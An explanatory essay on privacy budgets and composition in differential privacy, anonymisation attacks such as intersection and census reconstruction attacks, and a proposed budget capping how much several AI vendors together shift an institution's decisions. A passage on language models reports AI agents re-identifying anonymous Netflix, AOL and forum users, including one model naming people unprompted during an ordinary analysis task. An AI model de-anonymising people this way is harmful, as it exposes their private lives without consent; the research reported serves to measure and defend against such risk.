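# Bounding the combined influence of independent AI vendors on one institution

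## What privacy budgets and influence budgets are

An influence budget is a numerical limit on how far AI advice may shift an institution's decisions, over a stated period, from what they would otherwise have been. The idea comes from data privacy, where organisations that publish statistics about people use a number called a privacy budget to cap how much all the publications together can reveal about any one person. An institution such as a ministry or a hospital group may take advice from several vendors, and each vendor can limit its own influence while nobody adds up the total. Vendors here are companies that supply AI advice under their own names, whether or not they trained the models. The same problem arises in data privacy when several organisations each publish careful statistics about the same people, because an outsider who combines the publications may still learn something about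 one of them.

Privacy budgets are based on proved theorems. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on judging such guarantees. An influence budget covering several vendors is a proposal by analogy. It has no theorems and no known working example, so each step of the analogy needs checking.

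### Differential privacy

The theory behind privacy budgets is differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that turns data into published answers, not of the answers themselves. The procedure, or mechanism, must behave almost the same way whether or not any one person's record is in the data. The standard textbook, Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, states the condition as an inequality:

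P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here M is the mechanism, D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible outputs. Because D and D′ can be swapped, adding or removing one person's record raises or lowers the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection and less accurate answers. A common looser version adds a small term δ, roughly the probability that the bound fails, to the right-hand side.

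Probabilities are involved because the mechanism adds random noise. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) gives an example. An employer asks its health insurer on two consecutive days how many staff have claimed for a certain condition. The answer is 416 on the first day and 417 on the second, after one new employee has joined, so the employer learns something about the new employee's health. If the insurer adds noise, it might answer 420 on the first day and 415 on the second. Both figures are close enough to be useful, but the difference between them reveals nothing reliable about the new employee.

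The size of the noise determines ε. For a count, which one person can change by at most one, the noise can be drawn from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, which has a sharp peak and tails that fall off exponentially (Steinke, 2022, *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*). If ε = 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is a little under 3. Suppose the employer knows from every other employee's record that 416 of them have the condition, and puts the chance that the new employee has it at 10%. A noisy answer of 420 is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true count is 417 as if it is 416, so the employer's estimate should rise from 10% to about 15%. If the answer is 415, the estimate should fall to about 6%. No possible answer moves the estimate further in either direction, whereas the exact count would reveal whether the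 new employee has the condition.

*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) explains ε by how well a snoop could test whether a given person is in the data, accepting a 5% rate of false alarms. If the person is in the data, the test can detect them at most just over 8% of the time at ε = 0.5, and less than 14% of the time at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the calculated limit exceeds 100%, so this limit no longer restricts how often the test can succeed.

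Differential privacy is based on a comparison between two worlds. Kifer and colleagues describe a world A, in which an analyst uses your data, and a world B, in which the analyst runs the same analysis without it. Differential privacy limits only the difference between these worlds. Dwork and Roth give the example of a smoker whose insurance premium rises after a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. The study may have harmed him, but it would have reached the same finding without his record, so his privacy loss is close to zero.

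### Why a data holder keeps a budget

Noise protects a single answer, but if the insurer draws fresh noise each time, the employer can ask the same question a hundred times and average the replies. The typical error then shrinks from nearly 3 to about 0.3, small enough to clearly reveal a difference of one person. Refusing repeated questions does not solve this, since many different questions can reveal the same information. Whatever the method of protection, giving too many answers that are too accurate will destroy privacy. Dwork and Roth call this general result the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery.

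A data holder has to treat ε as a limited budget. Under the simplest rule, the epsilons of successive answers add up, so a hundred answers at 0.5 come to 50, which is too large to protect anyone. A data holder that sets a total of 2 can give four answers at 0.5, or twenty at 0.1 with five times as much noise in each. Steinke compares this to dividing a sum of money among the parts of a system, where giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate and the others less so. No theorem fixes the size of the total. Kifer and colleagues say that how large to make the total and how to divide it are among the most important policy decisions in opening data to analysts.

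Tools that keep the running total of privacy loss are usually called privacy accountants, as in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026). *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced two kinds. A filter halts the analysis before the total passes a preset limit, while an odometer reports the loss so far and needs no such limit.

A privacy accountant can use only recorded events. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures (2018)* recommends recording each event in a ledger as it happens and having a separate accountant compute the guarantee from the ledger afterwards. If mathematicians later find a tighter way to add up losses, the data holder can apply it to the old ledger.

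The amount of information available to the accountant also affects how many answers a filter can permit. *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2026) compares accountants at three levels. The first uses only rules fixed before the analysis begins, the second also has a record of which mechanisms ran, and the third has the questions and answers too. Taylor and colleagues proved that, for some sequences of releases, each step up lets a filter permit arbitrarily many more answers under the same guarantee, because the filter no longer has to guard against events known not to have happened. However, the moment at which a filter stops can itself reveal information, and they found that some natural-looking stopping rules based on the answers break the guarantee.

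### From one person's record to one vendor's advice

Differential privacy is already a limit on influence. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) describes it as a strict bound on the influence of any contributor to a computation. The paper applies it to collective choices, such as where a planner should put public facilities when the only evidence is residents' reports of their own locations. If no single report can change the outcome much, nobody gains much by lying. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) surveys such work in settings where privacy is not a concern.

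A privacy budget limits how much a published output can depend on one person's record. An influence budget uses the same comparison to limit how much an institution's decision can depend on whether a vendor departs from its baseline. The baseline serves as world B, and it is the advice or decision that would have occurred under a stated reference policy.

| | Privacy budget | Influence budget |
|---|---|---|
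| Whose effect it limits | one person, through a record | a vendor, through its advice |
| Comparison world | the same analysis without the record | the same decision with the vendor at its baseline |
| What must change little | the published output | the institution's decision |
| What the total covers | all releases about the same people | all AI advice to the same institution in the period |

Some published work already has parts of this. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, measures an AI adviser's power as the distance it can move events from what the person would have done with no adviser. The closest thing to a budget comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They compare a person's expected preferences θ at each time t under an AI system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀, and cap the sum of the distances d:

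Σₜ d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) ≤ B

B is the admissible cumulative influence budget, and a second cap limits how far preferences may move in any single step. The constraint covers one AI system and one person. It does not specify the distance measure, the size of B or the baseline.

The baseline is the hardest of these to choose. In privacy, the standard baseline is to leave the record out. An institution has several candidates, including no AI at all, the work of its own staff, or an earlier version of the vendor's product, and the same advice can look like strong influence against one and neutral against another. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention for some settings and a human tutor for education. For an institution that buys advice, "no AI" seems a poor default because it would count every useful correction against the budget, even though the institution pays the vendor in order to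 decide differently. A baseline of competent, disinterested advice fits the worry better. It also gives the right answer in a case like the smoker's. If any competent reader of the trials would report that a drug does not work, a vendor that reports it uses none of its budget.

The analogy is weaker in two other ways. The mechanisms that Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz study are for large numbers of participants. Their error shrinks as that number grows, because each participant's influence can shrink towards zero. An institution with three vendors has too few participants for this, and it wants each vendor to have some effect.

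Adding up one vendor's influence over many decisions differs from adding up several vendors' influence on one decision. The first resembles composition in privacy, which is how the guarantees of several mechanisms combine when someone sees all their outputs and each mechanism uses the same person's record. The second is more like several records changing at once in a single analysis, which privacy researchers handle separately as group privacy. Dwork and Roth show that a mechanism with parameter ε for one record has kε for a group of k, so the simple sum is the same in both cases. They also warn that the sharper composition bounds, which improve on the simple sum over many analyses, do not give the same gains for groups. A year's total across vendors would include both kinds of addition.

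### A health authority with three vendors

A regional health authority might use three vendors. Vendor A summarises medical evidence, vendor B drafts policy and vendor C scores procurement bids. The authority is deciding whether to pay for home blood-pressure monitors, and which ones. Vendor A's summary gives slightly more room to the favourable trials. An official pastes the summary into vendor B's system, which drafts a policy with a technical specification that happens to suit some manufacturers better than others. Vendor C then scores the bids against that specification. Each vendor has tested its own product and promises that it shifts the authority's decisions by no more than, say, five percentage points from the baseline. If the shifts all pointed the same way and added in full, the total could reach fifteen points without any vendor breaking its promise.

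Each vendor sees only its own traffic. To keep a total for the authority, an accountant would need at least the following:

- Who advised. The authority may have bought the tools through different departments, and none of the vendors need know that the others exist.
- On which decision. Vendor A's logs hold a question about clinical trials, and vendor C's hold a stack of bids. Nothing in either shows that both belong to the monitor purchase.
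- How much each piece of advice spent. This depends on the baseline and on what the authority did afterwards. A summary that no official read spent nothing, and vendor A has no way to tell that summary from one that settled the matter.

*Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-specialists by Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), describes the same problem among data users. Two professors each publish a harmless-looking figure from the same student database, and together the figures reveal private information about one student. Neither professor could easily have prevented this alone, since neither knew what others had published or would publish later. Even a vendor with a perfect record of its own conduct is in a similar position, because it doesn't know how other vendors are influencing the institution.

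The levels that Taylor and colleagues describe suggest how much partial knowledge would help, though their theorems are about privacy and nobody has proved a counterpart for influence. An accountant that had only the three promised limits would have to assume the worst of each vendor on every decision. If it also had a list of which vendor worked on which decision, it could exclude the combinations that never occurred. With the advice and the outcomes as well, it could recognise the unread summary. The 2018 advice about ledgers applies more directly. The authority could start recording who advised on what before anyone has agreed on a unit of influence, and calculate the totals later.

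Vendors could also continue to use per-party budgets, which set a separate limit for each vendor without accounting for the others, instead of one global budget. Kifer and colleagues consider this option for privacy, where separate research groups each get their own budget and sign contracts not to share what they learn. The guarantee then holds for each group in isolation, as long as the groups keep to the contract. The health authority cannot use this safeguard because it hired the vendors to combine their work.

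## How separately anonymised releases combine to expose people

Many organisations publish records about people without any privacy budget. They remove names and addresses and treat the rest as anonymous. The remaining details can still identify someone if another list pairs them with a name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population.

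Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every record has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others. To achieve this, the publisher makes the details vaguer, for instance by replacing an exact age with a range and hiding the last digits of a zip code. Anyone looking for a particular person then finds at least k matching records and cannot tell which one is that person's. *Data Protection's Composition Problem* (Fluitt, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) gives typical values of k as 5 to 10. The publisher leaves the sensitive column, such as the diagnosis, unchanged because researchers need it to be accurate.

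### Two hospitals and one patient

*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives an invented example of two publishers following this rule separately. Two hospitals in the same city publish their discharge records, the first in a 4-anonymous table and the second in a 6-anonymous one. An employer knows that Alice is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals, so he looks up her group in each table.

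| | Alice's group | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital | zip code starting 130, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (two patients) |
| Second hospital | zip code starting 130, under 35 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (two patients), cancer (two patients) |

The first table leaves three possible conditions for Alice and the second leaves four. Each hospital kept to its own rule, but only AIDS is in both tables, so the employer learns her diagnosis, which he could not have worked out from either table alone.

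Ganta and colleagues call this an intersection attack. It is a simple kind of composition attack, in which someone combines independently anonymised releases. The attacker takes a person who is in all the releases and follows three steps:

1. Use the person's known details to find their group in each release.
2. List the different sensitive values in each group.
3. Keep only the values that are on every list.

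If one value is left, the attacker knows the answer. If four are left and the attacker has no other information, each has a 25% chance of being right.

The attack needs two properties. The first is that the releases give exact sensitive values, so the true value is always on every list. The second is locatability, which means an attacker can tell which group a person is in from their non-sensitive details. Some anonymisation methods always have this property because they divide people by fixed ranges. Another method, microaggregation, groups similar people and publishes each group's average details. Ganta and colleagues found the right group for about 70% of people by choosing the one with the closest average.

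### How often the attack works

To measure the danger, Ganta and colleagues used two collections of census records, called Adult (30,162 people) and IPUMS (70,187 people). They treated occupation as the sensitive value. From each collection they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymised the samples separately and ran the attack on those 5,000. The simulated attacker knew seven other facts about each person, including age, education and marital status. With k = 5 in both samples, the results were:

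| | Adult (14 occupations) | IPUMS (247 occupations) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker learns the exact occupation | about 12% of people | about 60% |
| Attacker narrows it to four or fewer | more than 60% | about 95% |

These rates are high even though the groups were often much larger than the rule required, averaging close to 40 people in IPUMS. But the experiments assumed that the attacker always finds the right group, so they probably overstate the risk for microaggregation.

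At larger values of k, the attack was less successful, and third and fourth releases added little. But Fluitt and colleagues point out that two releases can each be 100-anonymous but not even 2-anonymous when combined, so a larger k does not guarantee protection.

The first hospital's table shows one weakness of k-anonymity. Another group in it consists of four patients in their thirties who all have cancer, so the group is large enough to pass but reveals everyone's diagnosis. Two stricter rules address this. ℓ-diversity requires a variety of sensitive values in each group, and t-closeness requires each group to resemble the whole table. Ganta and colleagues found that both rules reduced the damage but still left many people exposed, because a person's groups in two releases can each contain varied values but share very few of them. Both rules also made the data much less precise. In IPUMS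 with k = 10, the average group grew from 45 people to about 450 with ℓ-diversity and nearly 1,300 with t-closeness, at the settings they tried.

Ganta and colleagues did not present this as a flaw in the schemes, whose designers never intended them for use alongside independent releases. Some earlier methods allowed for other releases, but only ones the publisher already knew about, so they would not have helped the two hospitals.

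### Netflix ratings and language models

Wu, Xia and He (2017), in *Information Theory of Data Privacy*, distinguish two situations that are both called composition. In the first, someone asks many questions about a single dataset, as the employer did with the health insurer. In the second, several datasets describe the same people, as with the two hospitals. Wu and colleagues called the second almost unexplored.

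The best-known real case involves Netflix, which released about 100 million film ratings without customers' names for a competition to improve its recommendations. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that a handful of ratings could be enough to link a customer to a public profile on the film website IMDb. Their method compared films, scores and dates, gave extra weight to rarely rated films, and made a guess only when one candidate stood out. People had chosen to post their IMDb ratings, but a match could also reveal everything else they had rated on Netflix.

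This kind of attack used to take expertise and a method built for the particular data, but language models have made it much easier. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with AI agents that had only general instructions in plain language. The agents had to identify one customer among 1,000 from a few ratings whose scores and dates had been deliberately altered. With two ratings, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original method. An agent using Claude 4.5 did no better than the original method with two ratings, but nearly always succeeded with four or more.

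Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 anonymous search histories that AOL released in 2006. They chose histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. For ten of them, the agent gave a name that the researchers could corroborate from public records. In one case the searches pointed to a specialised profession, some local institutions and certain kinds of venue, a combination that fitted only one person although each detail fitted many. In a separate test on constructed data, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases when it was given an ordinary analysis task and not asked for a name.

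Lermen and colleagues worked with ordinary text instead of tables. They tried to match accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Language models summarised what people had written, searched for similar profiles and checked the best candidates. With a threshold at which 99% of the guesses were right, this method found about 45% of the true matches, compared with 0.1% for an adapted version of the Netflix method. These accounts were easier to match than most because their owners had openly linked to LinkedIn, though the researchers removed the links for the test. On a harder task, matching the same people across different film forums on Reddit, the method found less than 3%. A skilled investigator would notice the same clues, so the change is mainly in cost. In a related experiment, an AI agent that searched the web for a person's identity cost between $1 and $4 per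 profile.

### The 2010 US census

The largest test of this kind used statistics from a single publisher. The US Census Bureau had released more than 150 billion figures from its 2010 census. It treated individual records as confidential but assumed that tables of counts were safe, even for a census block with only one resident. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a one-person block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25–29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Together, the tables reproduce his confidential record, which none of them contains. For larger blocks, software treats each published count as an equation and looks for a set of records that satisfies them all.

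Hawes (2020), in *Differential Privacy and the 2020 Decennial Census*, describes how the Bureau tested this on the whole country:

1. The team rebuilt about 309 million records from the published tables. For 46% of the population, the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity were all exactly right.
2. They matched the records to commercial lists of names, addresses and ages. This produced 138 million putative matches, meaning that an attacker could attach a name to a record without yet knowing whether it was correct.
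3. They checked the matches against the confidential census and confirmed 52 million of them, or 17% of the population.

In its previous test of this kind, the Bureau had estimated the re-identification rate at 0.0038%, so according to Fluitt and colleagues the earlier assessments were too low by a factor of at least 4,500. Abowd and colleagues later refined the counts to 166 million putative and 68 million confirmed matches.

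Critics disputed what the matches proved. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would give people different identities. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much two reconstructions could differ. They found that if ages are grouped into the tables' age bands, only one set of records fits the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, so the objection fails at least for the 97 million people who live there.

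A stronger objection is that many blocks are so uniform that an attacker could guess each person's race and ethnicity from the majority of their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues found that this guess would produce 76 million confirmed matches, more than the reconstruction did. The national total is therefore a poor measure of harm, because it includes many people whose race and ethnicity an attacker could have inferred without their own records. Differential privacy makes the same comparison with a world B, in which the person's record is absent.

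The clearest harm is to people who differ from their neighbours. Abowd and colleagues identified 3.4 million such people. Each lived in a block with only one possible reconstruction, was the only person there of their sex and age band, and did not share the block's most common race and ethnicity. An attacker with accurate names, addresses and ages could match 2.4 million of them and would be right about their race and ethnicity 95% of the time, compared with less than 3% when guessing from the majority.

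Using 32 sets of census tables, the team found only one possible reconstruction for blocks that were home to about 83 million people. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised the number to 97 million. Those two sets had met the same publication rules as the others, and the extra exposure came from combining them with what was already public. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, conclude that a method for assessing risk has to cover every kind of data product, because they all contribute to the cumulative risk.

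### The same problem with advice

Fluitt and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a puzzle. A father tells a census taker that the ages of his three daughters multiply to 36 and add up to 13, and then mentions his oldest daughter. Eight combinations of whole-number ages multiply to 36, and two of those, (1, 6, 6) and (2, 2, 9), add up to 13. Only the second has a single oldest child. The remark about the oldest daughter would be almost useless alone, but it settles the ages once the other clues have narrowed them to two possibilities.

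Advice from several vendors could combine to settle a decision in a similar way, although this is an inference from the privacy research and not a published result about AI vendors. Suppose the health authority scores blood-pressure monitors out of 100, and one manufacturer's monitor would finish 5 points behind the leader if all three vendors stayed at their baselines. Vendor A's summary of the evidence, vendor B's technical specification and vendor C's assessment of the bid each add 2 points to that monitor's score. One or two of these would leave it in second place, but all three put it a point ahead, and the authority buys it. If each vendor had tested its own product with the other two at their baselines, it would have correctly reported that it changed no decision. The three reports would then total zero changed decisions, even though the vendors' combined advice determined the purchase.

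Fluitt and colleagues call a protection composable if the combined risk can be worked out from the separate parts, as it can with differential privacy but not with k-anonymity. In their furniture analogy, the total price of a table and four chairs can be calculated from the separate prices, but the floor areas of a bed, a desk and a dresser are not enough to tell whether all three will fit in a small room. Their lengths and widths would be more useful. The choice of unit matters for the monitors too. Counting the decisions each vendor changes on its own is not enough to work out their joint effect, but adding up the points is, since 2 + 2 + 2 is more than the gap of 5. An accountant with a record of the points could have warned the authority before it bought anything.

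## What composition theorems promise organisations that do not coordinate

The composition theorems of differential privacy apply whether one organisation runs all the mechanisms or several organisations run one each. Under the simplest theorem, the mechanisms' epsilons add up.

### The sum rule

Suppose k organisations hold data about the same person. Organisation j publishes an output yⱼ from a mechanism Mⱼ with parameter εⱼ, and each organisation draws its own random noise. Let D be the data with the person's record and D′ the data without it. An outsider collects all the outputs and works out how much more likely they are under D than under D′. Because the noise is independent, the probability of the whole collection is the product of the separate probabilities, and the ratios multiply too:

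P[y₁, …, yₖ | D] / P[y₁, …, yₖ | D′] = ∏ⱼ P[Mⱼ(D) = yⱼ] / P[Mⱼ(D′) = yⱼ] ≤ e^ε₁ × … × e^εₖ = e^(ε₁ + … + εₖ)

Steinke gives this proof, and the same steps with the inequality reversed show that the ratio cannot fall below e^−(ε₁ + … + εₖ). If one hospital uses ε = 0.5 and another uses 0.3, their ratios are at most 1.65 and 1.35, so the product is at most e^0.8, or about 2.23.

The outsider can then do anything with the outputs, such as subtracting one from another or giving them all to a language model. This post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee, because a calculation that uses only the outputs cannot add information about the person. The intersection attack on the two k-anonymous hospital tables was also post-processing, but those tables never had such a guarantee.

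Steinke also shows that no better rule is possible if the guarantee has to cover every output. Suppose each mechanism publishes a count with Laplace noise, and the person raises every count by one. If all the noise is positive, each ratio reaches its maximum, and their product equals the limit. However, the chance that all k draws are positive is 1 in 2ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for ten mechanisms.

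### A smaller total with a small chance of failure

Advanced composition relies on the worst case being rare. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the output that occurred, and with parameter ε it lies between −ε and ε. The loss is negative when noise makes the output wrongly suggest that the person is absent, so the losses from many outputs partly cancel out.

Steinke shows that the average loss is at most ε²/2 and its standard deviation at most ε. For k independent mechanisms, the average total is then at most kε²/2, with a standard deviation of at most ε√k. If the data holder accepts a small δ, the total ε is no more than:

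kε²/2 + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))

When ε is small, the second term dominates, so the total grows roughly with the square root of the number of mechanisms. With ε = 0.1 for each mechanism and a δ of one in a million, the two rules give these totals:

| Number of mechanisms | Sum rule | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |

At these settings the sum rule gives the smaller total for up to 30 mechanisms, so advanced composition does not help when three hospitals publish one table each. It helps a great deal when each hospital answers hundreds of questions. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan and Wang, 2021) also describes an optimal theorem, which Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath first proved. This theorem has a more complicated formula, but it gives the smallest total that the separate guarantees allow for any chosen δ.

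### Questions that depend on earlier answers

So far the outsider has chosen every question in advance, but in practice they may read one organisation's answer before deciding what to ask the next. This is called adaptive composition. The sum rule still holds if each mechanism satisfies its ε guarantee whatever the earlier answers were. In the proof, each probability becomes conditional on everything seen so far, and the ratios multiply as before.

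*Why Privacy Needs Composition* gives an example of what goes wrong without that condition. Each person in a dataset has a secret bit, a one or a zero. The first mechanism publishes a noisy copy of the list, in which each bit is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The second takes a user's guess at the whole list and publishes the true list if the guess is noticeably better than chance. Otherwise it publishes nothing. For a long list of random bits, an unaided guess almost never succeeds, so the second mechanism seems safe when tested alone. But a user who submits the noisy copy as the guess gets the true list nearly every time. The second mechanism is not differentially private, because differential privacy has to hold for every input, even very unlikely ones.

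The case is harder when several organisations run systems that answer questions over time. An outsider might question one hospital's system, then another's, and then return to the first with a question prompted by the second's answers. Henzinger, Safavi and Vadhan (2024) explain in *Concurrent Composition for Differentially Private Continual Mechanisms* that the first system's guarantee was proved for someone who talks only to that system, but the returning outsider has learned something elsewhere.

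Vadhan and Wang were the first to study this problem, which they call concurrent composition, partly because different organisations may set up systems covering some of the same people. They proved that the epsilons still add and that, for guarantees without a δ, the advanced and optimal composition theorems still hold.

The proof shows that, for any two datasets that differ by one record, everything a system with parameter ε outputs in a conversation can be simulated from one noisy bit. The bit indicates which dataset is real, and it is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or about 62% when ε = 0.5. The outsider therefore learns no more than they would by collecting one such bit from each system at the start, and the order of the questions makes no difference.

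Vadhan and Wang proved only a weaker result for guarantees with a δ. Lyu extended the standard theorems to that case in *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022). Henzinger and colleagues then proved theorems for systems whose data change during the conversation, as a hospital's do when it admits patients. These hold even if the outsider can influence the changes.

The outsider may also decide as it goes how much of the budget to spend on each question, or keep asking until an answer passes some threshold. Rogers and colleagues proved that a filter can still add up the epsilons actually spent. The advanced formula is not valid for those epsilons because it assumes they were fixed beforehand. Rogers and colleagues designed a different filter whose total grows at the same rate as the advanced formula's, though with larger constants.

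*Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies filters that use exact accounting, which tracks the full range of possible losses from each mechanism. It finds that these filters can exceed their limit when the analyst chooses budgets adaptively, even if every mechanism has a guarantee without a δ. The overrun is modest, growing only with powers of logarithms, and the sum rule has none.

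Together, these results imply that if organisations that do not coordinate each run a filter that stops at its own limit, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the limits. This holds regardless of the order of the questions and how the outsider divides them among the organisations.

### What one organisation can promise alone

Steinke writes that organisations using data about the same people do not need to coordinate to stop an attacker from combining what they release. This is true of the kind of guarantee, because if each organisation's release has a finite ε, the combined release has one too. No organisation needs to know what the others publish or when, which Ganta and colleagues call stand-alone design.

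The combined guarantee weakens as more organisations publish. One organisation at ε = 0.5 can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65. Ten such organisations have a total ε of 5, which raises the limit to 148. To keep the total at 0.5, each would have to use ε = 0.05 and add ten times as much noise. They could do this only if they knew how many of them there were, and that number could grow.

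Total privacy loss can also vary from person to person. If organisations hold data on separate groups of people, each person's loss depends only on the organisation that has their record. The overall guarantee is then the largest ε instead of the sum, a result known as parallel composition. A patient who has visited one hospital is better protected than one who has visited five, even if every hospital follows the same rules.

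The sum rule also depends on three assumptions:

- Each organisation draws its own noise. If two hospitals added the same random number to their counts, anyone could subtract one count from the other and learn the exact difference.
- All the organisations protect the same unit. If one hospital's ε covers a whole patient and another's covers a single visit, the second ε has to be multiplied by the number of visits before the two are added.
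- Every organisation has a finite ε. A table that lists exact diagnoses does not, so adding it to the collection makes the total infinite.

*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) shows that small differences in the unit of privacy can matter. Some systems protect the value of a person's record but not the number of records. Suppose two clinics serve different districts and each publishes its exact number of patients. Under this definition, neither clinic has any privacy loss. But if someone's recorded address changes from one district to the other, both numbers change, and together they can reveal the move. Parallel composition, which works when the unit is adding or removing a record, fails here.

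When the third assumption fails, careful organisations still limit their own contributions to the total privacy loss, though they cannot limit the total. Ganta and colleagues point out that differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever outside information is available, including badly anonymised releases. Whatever an outsider has learned from the exact table, a hospital's release with ε = 0.5 changes the odds of any further conclusion about the person's record by a factor of at most 1.65.

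These guarantees come from the organisations that release the data. Some systems instead give each recipient of the data a separate budget. *Big Bird* (2025) found that in these systems one recipient can learn more than its budget permits, even if the recipients do not collude.

### Applying the sum rule to advice

No published theorem covers the combined influence of several AI vendors on one institution, but the proof of the sum rule carries over if the vendors meet a similar condition. Let P be the probabilities in the real world and Q the probabilities in a world where every vendor follows its baseline policy. Let m be the next message from a vendor, and let h be the history, meaning everything that the vendors and the institution's staff have said so far. For every possible message and history, the condition is:

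e^−ε ≤ P[m | h] / Q[m | h] ≤ e^ε

Each message can have its own ε, and a vendor's total is the sum over its messages. The argument then has three steps:

1. The probability of a whole record of conversations is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given what came before.
2. The staff's own questions and comments are part of that record. If staff respond to the same history in the same way in both worlds, their contributions cancel out of the ratio. Only the vendors' messages remain, and their limits add up.
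3. The institution bases its decision on the conversations and on information of its own that is the same in both worlds. The decision is therefore post-processing, and its probability changes by at most the same factor.

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar comparison for the US census, imagining a world in which the Census Bureau replaces a person's response with a fixed, preselected one before producing its statistics. A vendor at its baseline is much like that replacement response, since it still gives advice but follows a reference policy.

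Suppose the regional health authority would approve a certain blood-pressure monitor with a probability of 10% if all its vendors stayed at their baselines. If each vendor's total is ε = 0.5, the probability of approval can rise no higher than this:

| Number of vendors | Total ε | Limit from the sum rule | Limit from the optimal theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 44.8% | 31.7% |
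| 10 | 5 | 99.4% | 60.4% |

For one vendor, the limit is 10% × e^0.5, or about 16.5%, and for three it is 10% × e^1.5, or about 45%. For ten, the same calculation gives more than 100%, so the useful limit comes from the probability that the authority rejects the monitor. That probability is 90% at the baseline, and ten vendors can reduce it to no less than 90% × e^−5, or about 0.6%.

The optimal theorem gives lower limits because three vendors can rarely all push as hard as possible in the same direction. All three noisy bits would favour the monitor only 5.4% of the time at the baseline, so a decision with a baseline probability of 5% could rise by the full factor of 4.48, to 22.4%. At a baseline of 10%, some approvals would have to come from weaker combinations of messages, in which one vendor's bit points the other way. The optimal limits also require each vendor's total to be fixed in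 advance, whereas the sum rule holds even if vendors set their limits as they go.

The limit must hold for every history, which is a demanding requirement. When an official pastes vendor A's summary into vendor B's system, vendor B receives text it may never have tested. Its product could stay close to the baseline on ordinary requests but depart sharply from it on this one, like the mechanism that published the secret list when given the right guess. Vendors that use the same underlying model may also depart from their baselines in related ways that separate tests would miss. It is also uncertain whether useful advice can have a finite ε, because the ratio is infinite if a vendor makes a recommendation that its baseline policy would never make.

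### Limits per person and limits per institution

A vendor might state its limit for each member of staff instead of for the whole institution. Privacy researchers convert between such units using group privacy, the rule that turns ε for one record into nε for n records. To prove the rule, they change one record at a time, and each change contributes a factor of at most e^ε.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) already uses this rule to limit the influence of an attacker who alters a machine-learning system's training data to get the model they want. Each model has a score, which is lower the closer the model is to the attacker's goal. If the training method is differentially private, altering n records cannot reduce the expected score below e^(−nε) times its original value. At ε = 0.1, the attacker would need to alter at least seven records to halve the expected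 score.

Suppose the health authority has 200 staff who use all three vendors. Each vendor promises that switching one person from its baseline advice to its real advice, with everything else unchanged, changes the probability of any decision by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1%. Moving everyone from baseline to real advice takes 200 × 3 = 600 such switches. The exponents add up to 600 × 0.01 = 6, so the combined factor could be as large as e^6, or about 403. The probability of a decision could then rise from 10% to 99.8%. To guarantee a total exponent of at most 0.5 under this rule, each vendor would have to limit its exponent to about 0.0008 per person.

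This total can be much too high if the vendors generate each person's advice separately. *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) studied a similar case in privacy, the local model, where each person's data is randomised independently before anyone collects it. The paper found that a group's privacy loss then grows roughly with the square root of the group's size when ε is small, as in advanced composition.

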